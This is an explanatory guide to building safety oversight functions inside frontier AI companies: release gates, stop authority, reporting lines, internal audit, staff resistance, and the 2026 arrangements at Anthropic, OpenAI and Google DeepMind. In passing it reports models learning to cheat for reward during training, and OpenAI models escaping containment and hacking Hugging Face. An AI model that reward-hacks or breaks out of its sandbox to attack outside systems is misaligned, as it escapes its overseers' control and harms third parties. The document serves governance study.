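# Introducing safety oversight inside AI developers against internal resistance

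## What safety oversight is and where it fits in building an AI model

Safety oversight inside a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence is the work of checking the company's own models for danger and acting on the results. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. All three train frontier models, meaning the most capable systems of their day, and have published policies on the catastrophic harm such systems might do, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Outsiders rarely get to examine a model before its maker starts using it, so much of the checking falls to the maker's own employees, whose findings can set their colleagues back by weeks.

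A safety oversight function is a team, officer or committee inside a company whose job is to check others' work for safety and to report or act on what it finds. For example, if a safety researcher finds a way to make models more honest, an overseer checks whether engineers applied that method to the model now in training and whether the evidence that it worked is sound. Security staff keep intruders out of the company's systems and protect the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The overseer checks whether security has reached the standard the company set.

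In daily work the boundaries are less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security as the company's safeguards. Monitoring is partly oversight, because software watches the model at work and pages staff when it detects something alarming. But somebody built that software and chose what it would watch. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and left some runs in which models used tools unmonitored. Someone who was not involved in that choice should judge whether it was sensible.

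Internal audit takes this separation furthest. An internal audit unit builds and approves nothing, and it reports to the board on whether the company's controls work as stated. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, places it in the "three lines" scheme that professional auditors use. In this scheme, the people who do the work manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and auditors check both. Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. The last problem may be the hardest to fix in AI, because few career auditors have trained a large model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the practical choices, including whether auditors examine only the model or also the system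 around it and the company's decision-making, and how much secret material they can see.

Each of these bodies needs a mandate, a written statement of what it may examine, demand and decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for a single person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, monitors whether the work gets enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. These mandates have begun to overlap with law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document to show how its practices align with California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice.

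The reporting line, meaning who the function answers to and who sets its budget, staffing and pay, is just as important. Anthropic's governance section is much vaguer on this. It requires that at least one board member receive any staff report about the officer's own conduct, but it doesn't specify who the officer reports to or who sets the officer's pay.

### A model's path, and whom a delay hurts

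Several groups have a stake in how quickly a model is developed and released. Research and engineering teams train it and compete with one another for computing power. Product and sales teams turn it into services and promise customers release dates. Senior management divides staff, money and chips among these teams and usually makes the final decision on a launch. The board of directors supervises management and can dismiss the chief executive. Investors supply the money and expect a return; at DeepMind, its parent company, Google, has this role.

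Building a model starts with management's decision to train it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, which occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months. An overseer has no model to test yet but can examine the plan. They can estimate the new model's likely abilities from the last one, and check whether safeguards for those abilities exist and whether the company could protect the weights from a determined thief.

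A delay at this point affects the researchers waiting to build the model and, less directly, investors. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is using the six weeks to shift technical staff to safety, security and alignment and to set up computing systems that better protect the weights. Amodei called the delays costly, but the cost is difficult to establish. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter hostile to the company, notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date. It also reports that the company had already warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue.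 The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Models at this stage often run code and use tools, and they may learn to cheat to get the reward. An overseer therefore has to check whether the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) actually contain the model, whether monitoring covers every run that needs it, and whether anyone responded to the alerts.

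OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the clearest example of how much time and computing safety oversight can take. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies widely between workloads. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

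Research and engineering bear nearly all of this. Safety researchers bear some too, because their experiments run on the same machines, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, stricter environments first. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats the full version as an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

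Before the public sees a model, the company's own staff use it, and testers probe it for dangerous abilities. This stage carries risks of its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways that none of its pre-deployment tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. An overseer who looked only at the original test results would have passed the model. They also needed to see how it behaved in real work and to have some say over who used it.

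Here too, a delay hurts researchers and engineers, who want the new model because it speeds up their own work. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* compares that with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry. It also cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, two weeks without the newest model is a real loss for a research team, and it is understandable that the period is short. The rule also exempts safety, security and alignment work. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies, and an oversight function could check those decisions.

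Oversight becomes visible to everyone at release. At this stage, the overseer can check the results of dangerous-capability tests and whether the filters against misuse withstand attack. Product and sales teams lose the most from a delay, and management feels it when competitors gain ground. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

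After release, oversight shifts to monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this stage as protection against misuse and misalignment at scale, with procedures for responding to and disclosing incidents. An overseer can ask whether the safeguards that justified the launch are still running. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to either follow the practices described there or report its departures from them. Stopping at this stage takes away something customers already pay for, which hurts them as well as the sales team, so I expect it to be the hardest stop to order.

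### Advice, a release gate and stop authority

In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He still ordered thorough tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

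On that account the staff gave advice and Amodei made the decision. If he had ignored their warning, the launch would have gone ahead on schedule. A release gate is a point that a model or product cannot pass until a named person or body has approved it. With a gate in place, the launch would have waited for approval whether or not anyone had raised an alarm. Stop authority is the power to delay or halt training, internal use or release, subject only to a defined appeal. With that power, the safety staff could have ordered the delay themselves, and if Amodei had disagreed, he would have had to appeal, perhaps to the board. They could also have used it at any time, including weeks before launch or months after, whereas a gate works only when a model reaches it.

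Real arrangements combine these. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI, its recommendations range from approval to requests for more testing or stronger protection. They are advice, since company leadership can approve or reject them under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability, regardless of release plans. A board committee sits above both the group and company leadership and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. This gives the committee stop authority over releases, but OpenAI does not describe it as having that authority over training, where the company made its most expensive halts of 2026.

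At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together judge whether a Risk Report is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create much of the same risk, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. This prevents managers from acting alone on the argument that a company in a race would find most tempting. The policy's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, so it is unclear whether the officer can block a decision or only advise on it.

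### Chronology

These dates are enough to place the cases that come later.

- **26 January 2014.** Google buys DeepMind and agrees to set up an ethics and safety board. Three years on, as The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* recounts, DeepMind still refuses to name the members.
- **19 September 2023.** The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
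- **17 November 2023.** OpenAI's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- **December 2023.** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024.** OpenAI announces its board's Safety and Security Committee.
- **24 February 2026.** Anthropic replaces its policy with what Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, and gives up its commitment to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals do.
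- **18 August 2026.** OpenAI discloses its two-week pause in reinforcement learning.
- **31 December 2026.** Deadline for six companies to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The date puts into practice the voluntary White House accord of September, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported at its signing.

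## Finding out who resists and why

Few people inside an AI company will say that they oppose safety checks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society for *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*. Most respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices listed, including testing a model for risks before release. Resistance tends to appear later, when a particular check threatens a launch date or somebody's share of the computing chips. Someone setting up an oversight function therefore learns little by asking colleagues whether they care about safety, and more by talking to people who have already tried to do oversight work.

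### What ethics staff met in product teams

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account. It focuses on people whose job was to bring ethical concerns, largely about fairness, into product development at technology companies. The researchers spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They also approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role, so the study includes little of the resisters' own view.

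Product teams were mostly friendly, and one interviewee said people kept telling her they were happy to help. But they had no time, and product managers controlled their schedules. Senior managers set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and ethics staff met resistance when a recommendation seemed likely to change one. Teams made this worse by asking for advice late, often after they had trained the model, when even sensible changes had to be rushed. Interviewees who had joined projects at the design stage reported much better experiences.

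The second barrier was measurement, because companies steer their teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics work rarely improves them. A doctoral student interned at a company that made its money from user engagement, where his team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving activity on its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

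Constant reorganisation did less obvious damage. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on personal contacts, so they lost some of their influence with each reshuffle.

Without a formal process for raising concerns, people who raised them did so at their own risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and to have no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds ran the greatest risk, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. An overseer should therefore hesitate to take silence in a meeting as agreement.

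*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people doing similar work at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked alone and eleven volunteered their own time. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, above all from the press, and some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Accountability was also weak. One interviewee kept running into the question "Whose job is this?", and a data scientist who saw ethical problems said that more senior people made the decisions. In companies like these, a concern can go unaddressed without anyone opposing it, because nobody is responsible for answering it. At a workshop after the interviews, several groups recommended letting people at many levels of the company veto an AI system.

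### Evidence from frontier developers

Both studies predate today's frontier safety teams. Ali and colleagues published in June 2023, a few months before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their first frontier safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. A frontier team deals with rarer and far worse harms than those of a biased algorithm. It can also point to test scores and a written policy, which probably eases the measurement problem. Launch pressure is less likely to have eased.

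Newer research fills only part of the gap. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. They concluded that the work had become more professional but that practitioners often still lacked training and organisational support. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies. Three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence about resistance therefore comes from people's accounts of it afterwards.

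In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, some of them university researchers, who red-team generative AI, meaning that they attack a system to find its failures before others do. Eleven said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team broke into the system behind a weather forecasting product. At first the company's leaders thought that the team's fake disaster reports might make good publicity. Once they understood that the flaw lay in the system's architecture and that fixing it meant rebuilding, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

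Staff at the frontier companies are harder to study. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, surveyed some of them. Most did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was serious, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode with the group's founder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter when the group campaigned among the company's employees. The initiative, now called AIWI, has since designed a longer anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six frontier companies.

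In a Movchan Agency poll reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named blacklisting and 40% named losing their shares in the company. An agency's poll is weak evidence of how common silence is, but the motives are believable.

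Journalists have found a different mood among technical staff in 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between the models' power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Some staff have urged their executives to pause. If these sources are typical, researchers resist oversight less than product managers did in 2022, and more of the resistance comes from the people responsible for revenue and competitive position. But people who talk to reporters are a self-selected group, and researchers who want the whole industry to slow down may still resist giving a colleague the power to stop their own training runs.

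### Two ways a safety policy fails

Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between a company's formal safety policy and what its teams do, or between what its teams do and the intended result. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who announces a reform but is not in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

Sociologists call it policy-practice decoupling when teams ignore the policy. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing every product and that ethical issues rarely surfaced in a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI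 or ethics team at their company.

In means-ends decoupling, people follow the policy but it fails to make anyone safer. Ren and colleagues interviewed a tester at a large social media platform where an AI system writes comments under users' posts. His team of four divides up a list of keywords, each member watches for their own, and they don't discuss anything outside the list. They could complete every check and still miss a cruel comment that used none of the listed words.

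Ali and colleagues, drawing on earlier organisational research, argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common kind. Outsiders now treat an ignored policy as a moral failure, so companies carefully carry out their policies, even where nobody can measure the results. Frontier developers publish their policies and face close scrutiny, so an overseer there should look hardest for checks that teams complete faithfully but that catch nothing. People who complain about a useless check are right, and the overseer should replace it. If a team is instead ignoring a good check, the overseer has to find out who allows it.

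### The case against added oversight

People who resist often have good reasons, and the first is that reviews miss things. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests caught the failures of its model for long-running tasks. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model drift towards attacks those colleagues have already prepared for. But resisters cause some of this weakness themselves. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. A review staffed like that and begun after the product is finished will find little, and its poor record is almost no evidence of what an early, well-staffed review would find.

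Vague criteria annoy engineers even more. When ethics staff offered them tools for measuring fairness, some asked "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" and often there was no clear answer. The same difficulty exists at the frontier, where *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists getting developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently as an unsolved problem. A team cannot plan around a standard that the reviewer sets afterwards. Engineers may also suspect, with some reason, that vagueness benefits the reviewer. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy departments which found that ambiguous rules gave in-house experts more autonomy and power. Agreeing on the threshold before work starts would meet much of this objection, though some harms have no sensible numerical threshold.

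Executives are more likely to say that rivals do not wait. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, feared that an agreed pause might break antitrust law, and faced strong competition from Chinese start-ups. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, but that some might not agree. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model a month later, a delay protects the public for only that month, and the company may lose its lead. This is a serious argument about harms that any sufficiently capable model makes possible, but it does not apply to a company's own accidents. When OpenAI's models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, the damage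 did not depend on what any rival was about to release.

Another objection is that releasing in steps teaches more than testing does. A company gives a new model to a few users, fixes what goes wrong and then widens access. There is good evidence for this. OpenAI discovered the faults of its long-running model through limited internal use. One product in the study by Ren and colleagues was an AI therapy service. Psychologists had advised on its training, yet users were often confused or dissatisfied when it sent them a standard psychological questionnaire. The method works when harm is small, appears quickly and can be undone, but not for stolen weights or instructions that help somebody make a pathogen. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has criticised release by trial and error. An overseer can accept most of the argument for releasing in steps by reviewing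 each widening of access, not only the first.

Finally, a reviewer loses nothing by holding back a harmless model but could lose their career by passing a dangerous one, so one would expect reviewers to be too cautious. This is a fair description of a secure official with a veto, but the people Ali and colleagues met had no veto and put their careers at risk whenever they asked for a delay. It doesn't quite fit reviewers paid partly in company shares either, since a costly delay hurts them too. Whether a reviewer leans towards caution or silence depends a good deal on who sets their pay.

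### When a review pays

Arithmetic shows where these objections bite. Let p be the chance that a model has a severe flaw, q the chance that the review catches it, L the loss if the flaw does its damage, and D the cost of the delay. The review pays if

p × q × L > D

As an illustration, not an estimate for any real model, suppose that p is 2%, q is 50% and D is $5 million. Then p × q is 1%, and the review pays only if L exceeds $500 million. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, while users and bystanders bore the rest, the total loss must exceed $5 billion before the review pays for the company. If the total loss would be $2 billion, the review is worth its cost to society but not to the company, so a manager who refuses it has understood the company's interest correctly.

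The objections change particular terms:

- **Reviews catch little.** If q is 10%, the total loss must exceed $2.5 billion for the review to pay for society, and $25 billion for it to pay for the company.
- **Rivals do not wait.** If a competitor's model would cause half the harm anyway, only half of L counts, and both of the original thresholds double.
- **Delay is expensive.** A late release can cost a developer customers and its technical lead, as Inc. Russia notes in its summary of Mills's reporting. With D at $100 million, the thresholds are $10 billion and $100 billion. An early review that costs only $500,000, because nobody has to redo finished work, brings them down to $50 million and $500 million.

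The formula assumes that managers always act on what a review finds. If they act only half the time, the review is worth half as much. False alarms also add to D.

The gap between the company's interest and the public's is wider for the worst harms, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $61 billion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in early 2025, faces a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw that would do $1 trillion of damage. With q still at 50%, the review is worth $50 million to the world but at most about $3 million to the company, less than the $5 million the delay costs.

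Nobody knows p or L with any precision, which is why the intern's team could not prove its case. Each side can choose numbers that suit it. One engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her firm put shareholders first and aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Fines and legal liability would raise the share of the loss that such a company bears, and the people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that financial penalties would make leaders take the work more seriously.

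### Listing who can block the function

The best starting point is one recent launch or training run, because people tend to describe the official process as tidier than it was. The overseer reconstructs who set the date, who allocated chips and staff, who could have asked for a review and didn't, and who made the final decision. The list of possible resisters should include everyone whose inaction could have stopped a review, not only those with a formal veto. It should also include allies such as safety researchers, who also lose computing time when monitoring expands.

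The overseer then talks to each person privately and asks about their most recent delay, which gets more useful answers than asking what they think of safety. It helps to record the loss in terms the person uses, such as weeks or a missed quarterly goal, and then ask which part of the calculation they dispute. The entries below are guesses to correct in those conversations.

| Who | How they can block | What they would lose | What might change their mind |
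|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Overrules the function or leaves it short of money | The lead over rivals, investors' confidence | Rivals accepting the same rule; a loss that would fall on the company |
| Head of research | Withholds chips or access to unfinished models | Weeks of a training run | Checks that run alongside training; a real flaw found early |
| Product manager | Asks for the review when it is too late to matter | A launch date, a quarterly goal, perhaps a promotion | A fixed review period, agreed before anyone announces a date |
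| Engineers on the product | Answer slowly or leave all the work to the reviewer | Time, and a design they may have to redo | A clear pass mark; a first look at the design stage |
| Sales staff | Promise a customer a date before the review | The customer, and pay tied to the sale | Early notice of which products need a long review |
| Company lawyers | Limit what reviewers may see or write down | Control over documents that a court could demand | Agreed rules on who reads the findings |

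The last column is the easiest to fill with wishful thinking. To guard against this, the overseer can ask each person to name, in advance, a result that would change their view. A head of research might agree to support the function if it found a serious flaw, within three days, in a model their team believed was sound. That person doubts the value of q, and a successful trial could win them over. Someone who cannot name any result is probably defending something in the third column, and the overseer will have to reduce that loss or find a senior manager willing to impose it.

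Before relying on the list, the overseer should check it against behaviour by comparing the reviews the policy required with those that took place, and by asking a few product managers whether they know the function exists. The overseer should also redo the list after every reorganisation; the intern's three bosses, for example, would each have needed an entry.

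## Choosing the function's powers and its place in the company

The list of people who can block a review is a rough guide to the powers the function needs. If product managers mostly ask for review too late, a release gate solves much of the problem, because nobody can launch without asking. A gate doesn't help if a head of research keeps unfinished models away from reviewers, so the function then needs a written right of access. If the chief executive is the most likely obstacle, the reporting line matters more than the gate or the right of access. Asking for every power at once may unite everyone on the list against the function, so the overseer should know which powers the function could manage without.

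### Six decisions, in order

The first decision is what the function covers. A mandate limited to public releases would have missed OpenAI's worst incident of 2026, in which a model it had not released broke into Hugging Face's systems. Companies still treat internal use unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies to models that outsiders can use, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight. Anthropic must include an internal model in its Risk Reports if it judges the model significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, or if it is using the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The simplest way to define coverage is to list events, such as the start of a large training run, the first use by staff and the first use by outsiders. Teams can argue for weeks about whether a model is dangerous, but it is hard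 to dispute that staff have begun using it.

The company also has to choose whether the function advises or decides. Advice causes less resentment, and engineers may raise a problem sooner with someone who cannot stop their project. But advice is weakest close to a deadline, when a manager has most reason to ignore it. A sensible split is to require the function's approval for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, and to have it advise on the rest. One named executive could still overrule the function in writing. Management would then keep the final decision but could not go ahead because someone forgot to consult the function.

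The reporting line determines how useful either power is. A function inside the research division sees models early, but its boss's work is delayed whenever it finds a problem. A function in the legal department is further from the launch schedule, but the lawyers may prefer that reviewers write less down. A function that answers only to the board is the most independent, but engineers won't know its staff, who will hear about projects late. The best compromise is probably to report to the chief executive on daily business and to a board committee on findings, with a right to meet that committee without managers present.

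The function also needs access to what it reviews. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside safety organisations would work as embedded assessors. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics noted that none of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Some limits on outsiders make sense because they could leak secrets, but an internal function with the same limits would learn of a launch only when the product team chose to mention it. The easiest useful things to ask for are access to the launch calendar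 and the right to talk to any employee without permission.

Managers can use the budget to undo the powers and independence given to a safety team. Reviewers need computing power as well as salaries, and a team that borrows it from the researchers it reviews can run tests only when those researchers have some to spare. The mandate should therefore fix a yearly computing allowance. Reviewers' pay is harder to separate from the company's success, since many staff own shares, but it can at least be set by a board committee instead of the managers under review.

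When the company overrules the function, one named person should sign the reasons, and the board should receive them with the function's objection attached. Anthropic does something similar. When its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, they must pass the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors can read criticism that management rejected.

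### Four places to put the function

| Design | Strength | Usual failure | Resistance it provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists inside engineering teams | They see a design before anyone builds it | They depend on the team's manager for promotion and soften their findings | Little, until a specialist takes a problem outside the team |
| Central review team | It applies one standard to every product and can hold a release gate | It hears late, knows less detail and builds up a queue | Strong, from product managers and sales staff who lose launch dates |
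| Internal audit | It gives the board independent evidence on whether controls work | It arrives after the event and may check documents more than models | Moderate, from lawyers wary of written findings and from safety staff whose own work it examines |
| Board committee or outside trust | It outranks the chief executive | It meets rarely and knows mainly what managers tell it | Strong but quiet, from the chief executive and investors |

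The interview studies support the first two rows. Ethics staff did better when they joined a project early, though testers who knew the builders' methods tended to try attacks the builders had already prepared for. Few product managers had heard of a central team.

A company that can set up only two of these should choose a small central team and a board committee. The team gives the committee something to read besides management's account. If the chief executive overrules the team, nobody else will know unless there is a committee. Specialists inside teams are the best next addition, because they tell the central team what is coming. Audit can wait until there are controls to examine, but it should not wait long, because the central team will also make mistakes.

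### The three lines model

The auditors' three lines model combines these designs, with engineering teams as the first line, the oversight function as the second, and internal audit as the third.

For example, a company might require software to monitor any training run in which a model uses tools. The training team turns the monitoring on and responds to its alerts. The oversight function decides which runs need monitoring and checks that the team complied. Some months later, an auditor picks 20 runs from the records, checks whether monitoring was on in each, and asks whether the oversight function noticed any runs where it was off. The board then learns about failures by the safety staff as well as the engineers.

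The arrangement stops working when one group does two of these jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a team that assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and also designed ways to contain them. Combining the jobs makes good use of scarce experts, but it means the people who design a safeguard also judge whether it is good enough. A small company may have no alternative, but it can still have someone other than the designer approve each safeguard and an outsider check the approval.

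### Internal audit at a frontier company

The fullest plan for the third line is *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Francesca Gomez and four colleagues. They draw on professional auditing standards and other industries because they found little evidence that anyone was yet checking whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks across the whole organisation.

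An audit can examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's decision-making. An audit of the model tests, for example, whether its filters block dangerous requests. It gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs experts who are hard to find, delays releases, and goes out of date as attackers find new tricks. System audits look at access controls, logs and incident response, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of that work. They show whether the company would notice a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed. Governance audits are cheap because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they can mislead when a company's practice doesn't match its paperwork. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper, but intruders exploited known vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched.

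Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company and hiring outside specialists for particular audits. In-house auditors know the organisation and can work with secret material, but outsiders may accuse the company of judging its own work. Engineers who move into audit may check controls they built, so they need a cooling-off period, as banking supervisors advise. A wholly outsourced team is quick to set up and looks independent, but it requires sending sensitive information outside the company. Companies can change their arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024, when it moved from outsourced audit to a mixed arrangement and then to a largely in-house team.

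Traditional auditing fits frontier AI worst in its frequency. Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, while developers release a major model about every 110 days, so roughly three models would appear between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or two-fifths to half of the time between models. Gomez and colleagues keep yearly audits for governance and stable systems, add quarterly ones for the riskiest areas or after an incident, and suggest automated checks of logs and access controls. The automated tools then need checking too. For model tests, this timing suggests that audits cannot replace a release gate, because their findings will usually concern a model that customers already have.

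Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need, which is a security risk when that includes model weights. The paper proposes matching access to the question being audited. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little security risk, and auditors need them to plan their work. Written procedures show how a control should work, while interviews and incident records show whether it does. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, and only operational audits showed that staff were not following them. Logs, test results and weights are the most dangerous to share, so the company can limit how much an auditor sees and for how long, or provide them in a sealed-off room. OpenAI once gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models. If an auditor cannot see enough even under such controls, the report to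 the board should offer only limited assurance and explain the gap. This requirement is worth writing into the mandate, since directors may otherwise mistake a partial audit for a clean one.

### The bodies that exist in late 2026

Anthropic has given one officer the most explicit set of duties. The policy in force since July 2026 adds several checks that do not depend on that officer's courage. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted. Staff can report a suspected breach to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. According to Anthropic, the Trust has also had the power since April to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

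One weakness is that the board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Another is that the outside firm's review, about once a year, will check only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A company could pass that review every year with tests that catch nothing, a form of means-ends decoupling that careful compliance tends to hide. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Trust, and it is the only body that can stop them from weakening the policy.

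OpenAI reorganised its safety oversight during 2026. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. In its November account of the process, OpenAI wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go to the group. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the governance framework, and material changes go to the committee for oversight.

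The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin, neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold separate responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking, and OpenAI says that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. That arrangement could work well, because specialists sit closer to the research. The risk is that nobody below Jain sees how moderate findings in different areas combine. The governance framework refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for detail on who decides about deployment, but OpenAI was rewriting that older document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

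Several bodies at Google DeepMind share safety oversight. A Launch Review forum has the power to approve model releases (Google, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a council that evaluates projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams. The chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice-president, Helen King, lead it. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a separate AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and recommends safety measures. An AGI Futures Council sits above these bodies and includes senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

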